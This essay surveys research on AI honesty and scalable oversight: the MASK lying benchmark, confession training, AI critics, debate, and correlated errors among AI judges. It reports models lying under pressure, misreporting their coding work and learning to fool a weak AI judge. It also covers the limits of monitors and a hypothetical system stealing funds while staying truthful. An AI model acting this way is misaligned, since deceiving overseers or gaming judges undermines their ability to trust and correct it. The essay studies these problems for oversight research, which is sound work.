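Writing a misleading press statement at a user's request is a different fault from misleading that user. Scale Labs' *MASK* describes a private set of 500 cases, in which about half the disinformation prompts ask directly for a false claim. The pharmacist's situation is closer to another group, 27 per cent of the set, in which the model receives private facts and encouragement to give the user a false account. She can't work out from a single score for all the cases how a model would behave in hers.

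The score also counts a response as not lying if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. Such responses make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the total. A model that dodged every question would therefore get a perfect honesty score but be useless for oversight.

### Whether honesty improves with capability

Accuracy seems to improve as models become more capable. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared scores on public tests and found that among models with fewer than about 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), those that reasoned better tended to be less truthful. In larger models, reasoning and truthfulness rose together, with a correlation of 0.72 among 34 leading models. Despite its title, the paper measured truthfulness rather than lying.

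The evidence on whether more capable models are more honest is mixed. In a forum post about *The MASK Benchmark*, its creators wrote that they were confident that honesty did not improve with scale, but not confident that it got worse. *Smarter models lie less*, a later forum analysis, compared MASK scores with three tests of ability and found positive correlations of 0.15 to 0.52, though the lowest could easily be due to chance. The findings may differ because the later analysis included newer models and measured capability by test results instead of computing power.

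Scale Labs' scores show why an overall trend may be the wrong thing to look for.

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 53.0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 49.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 46.8 |

Anthropic's newer model scored much higher than its predecessor, while DeepSeek's updated model scored no higher than the one before it. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) argues that reasoning before answering makes models more honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit that claim, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored about the same however much it reasoned.

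*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a similar test, in which models of about the same size and accuracy differed widely in honesty. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, by an independent researcher, tested seven newer models and found that most still fitted the original pattern. Two were far more honest than that pattern predicted and were also among the most accurate.

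Honesty therefore seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains a model. That is encouraging for supporters of a standard, because it suggests that developers can make capable models honest but that some won't without pressure.

The results most relevant to the hospital are from 2026 and concern how honestly AI systems report on their own work. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports a 4.6 per cent rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also says that Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour in its automated audit. Anthropic was testing its own products, so outsiders would need to repeat the tests on ordinary work before relying on the figures.

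### Training models to confess

MASK measures honesty, while OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to be honest. After answering, the model is asked to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about.

A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting a fault doesn't lower the score for the main answer, and it raises the score for the confession. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the lengths wrong, then reported in its confession that it had not complied.

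OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. That figure covers all the tests, not only those in which the model broke an instruction. If it broke instructions in 40 per cent of the tests, for instance, it would have failed to report 11 per cent of its violations.

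One experiment used a weak AI judge that the model could fool. During training, the model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses when writing its main answers, which became less accurate even as the judge rated them more accurate. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate. OpenAI thinks this is because telling the truth and pointing to the evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story.

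That explanation applies best to conduct that leaves evidence. The words in a sentence are easy to count, and a hospital's computer can record which tests a system ran. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Honesty training can't remove such errors. OpenAI also describes the work as a small proof of concept that reveals misconduct but does not prevent it.

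### Using AI to check AI

One AI system might catch a mistake that another can't recognise in its own work. Evans and colleagues compare people judging the claims of a far more capable AI to a hunter-gatherer judging whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. They propose that AI take over some of the judging, starting with a model trained to imitate human evaluators. This model would make some mistakes, but it could work faster and cover more subjects than any person.

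Evaluators could then combine several such models from different developers, so that their individual biases would tend to cancel out. Evans and colleagues are unsure how far a group of models that all imitate people could surpass people. They see more promise in a repeated process in which a person judges answers with help from many copies of the current system, and the next system is trained to imitate those judgements. Each round would give the person better assistants, but any error that she and her assistants missed would carry over into the next system's training.

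An AI assistant can help even if people don't trust its overall judgement, because a specific criticism is often easier to check than a whole program. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. Evaluators preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases involving naturally occurring errors, and it caught more bugs than the reviewers did. It also reported some bugs that did not exist, but people working with it raised fewer false alarms than the model did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

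### Debate

The judge must still decide whether a critic's objections are right. In debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method works only if a false answer is harder to defend against a capable opponent than a true one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories the judges had not read. The debaters had the stories and could quote them, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time.

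| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. By contrast, when Wen and colleagues trained a single model to win approval, it became better at getting wrong answers accepted. Much of the difference may be due to debaters having an opponent who can point out missing evidence.

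The judges in that experiment lacked only a text, however, and the debaters could show them parts of it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the whole question but was less able than the debaters to answer it. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer. On these tasks, debate had mixed results compared with having the judge answer alone.

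*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on subjects closer to those a public standard would cover, by having people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved accuracy by 10 per cent compared with a single AI adviser. The improvement was 15.2 per cent for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 per cent for sceptics who had started out wrong, the group that most needed correcting. The researchers counted the accepted scientific answer as correct, so the experiment can't show whether debate would help people notice that the accepted answer was wrong.

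Oversight is also harder when the overseer is much less capable than the system it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied games in which a weaker AI overseer faced a stronger system. They rated general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher normally wins about ten contests in eleven. At that gap, they estimated that the overseer would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game but only 10.0 per cent when looking for flaws hidden in code. They expected both rates to fall further as the overseen systems became stronger.

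Debate also has trouble with long arguments. Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a debater could build an argument with so many steps that the opponent knew it was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. The judge then has no good way to tell a flawed argument from a sound but complicated one. Researchers have since proposed versions of debate to deal with this, mostly with mathematical arguments for why they should work.

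### When the judges make the same mistakes

All these methods add a second system to catch what the first one misses. How much that helps depends on whether the two miss different things. Suppose each of two AI judges misses 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent

If they miss exactly the same errors, both will miss 10 per cent, and the second judge adds nothing. The real figure is probably between these two. Suppose all the judges miss the same 5 per cent of errors, and each misses the rest of its 10 per cent independently.

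| Number of judges | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a shared blind spot | Missed by all, if identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

When the judges share a blind spot, the second catches nearly half the errors the first missed, and the next three catch almost none of the rest. If five judges approve the dosing program, the hospital may believe the risk is one in a hundred thousand when it is one in twenty.

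Real models do share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

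Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. In simplified form:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right should agree on about 81 per cent of them if their errors are independent. If they actually agree on 95 per cent, their similarity is about 0.73, where 0 means no more agreement than independent errors would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

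Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. When a weaker model supervised a stronger one's training, the stronger one improved more if the two had different knowledge.

Neither study tested an official accuracy standard, but such a standard could easily make the problem worse. If regulators required every developer to train on the same approved answers, the judges and the systems they judged would both learn any mistakes in those answers. Debate might not help, because a judge that had learned the same mistake would tend to rule against the debater who was right.

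Evaluators could partly measure how much two judges' blind spots overlap by planting errors and counting how many both judges miss. If each judge misses 100 of 1,000 planted errors, about 10 shared misses would suggest that their misses are independent, while about 100 would mean that the second judge is redundant. At least one judge needs evidence the others lack, such as new experiments or patients' records, to find a blind spot that everyone shares.

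### What a standard helps people oversee

A shared standard is most useful for statements about a system's own conduct. Evaluators can check a computer log to see whether the hospital's system ran a test, so they could penalise a false report even if they disagreed about science or politics. An honest report of this kind is also likely to be truthful, because the system usually has the information it needs to report correctly.

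Evans and colleagues add that statements are easier to monitor than actions. People can understand only a limited number of languages, so a system has to use one of these to communicate with them, and fairly simple software can record and check many of its statements. Nothing similar limits how a system might run a power grid or direct a swarm of drones, so checking those actions for safety may take another sophisticated system.

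The standard would help less with a harmful action that nobody asks about. In one example, a system instructed to increase its owner's bank balance while remaining truthful could steal from other people's accounts. It would have to tell the truth if asked where the money came from, but the rule would not stop the theft. The owner would still need to limit what the system could do, and would need a reason to ask about the money.

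A standard of truth also can't determine what an AI system should aim for. A truthful system could report that the dosing program trades a slightly higher risk of side effects for better pain relief, but doctors and patients would have to decide whether that trade-off was right.

Errors in the standard itself are the hardest for these methods to catch. In 1981, a system that blamed ulcers on acid would have had no reason to report a mistake, and a second system trained on the same textbooks would have approved its answer.
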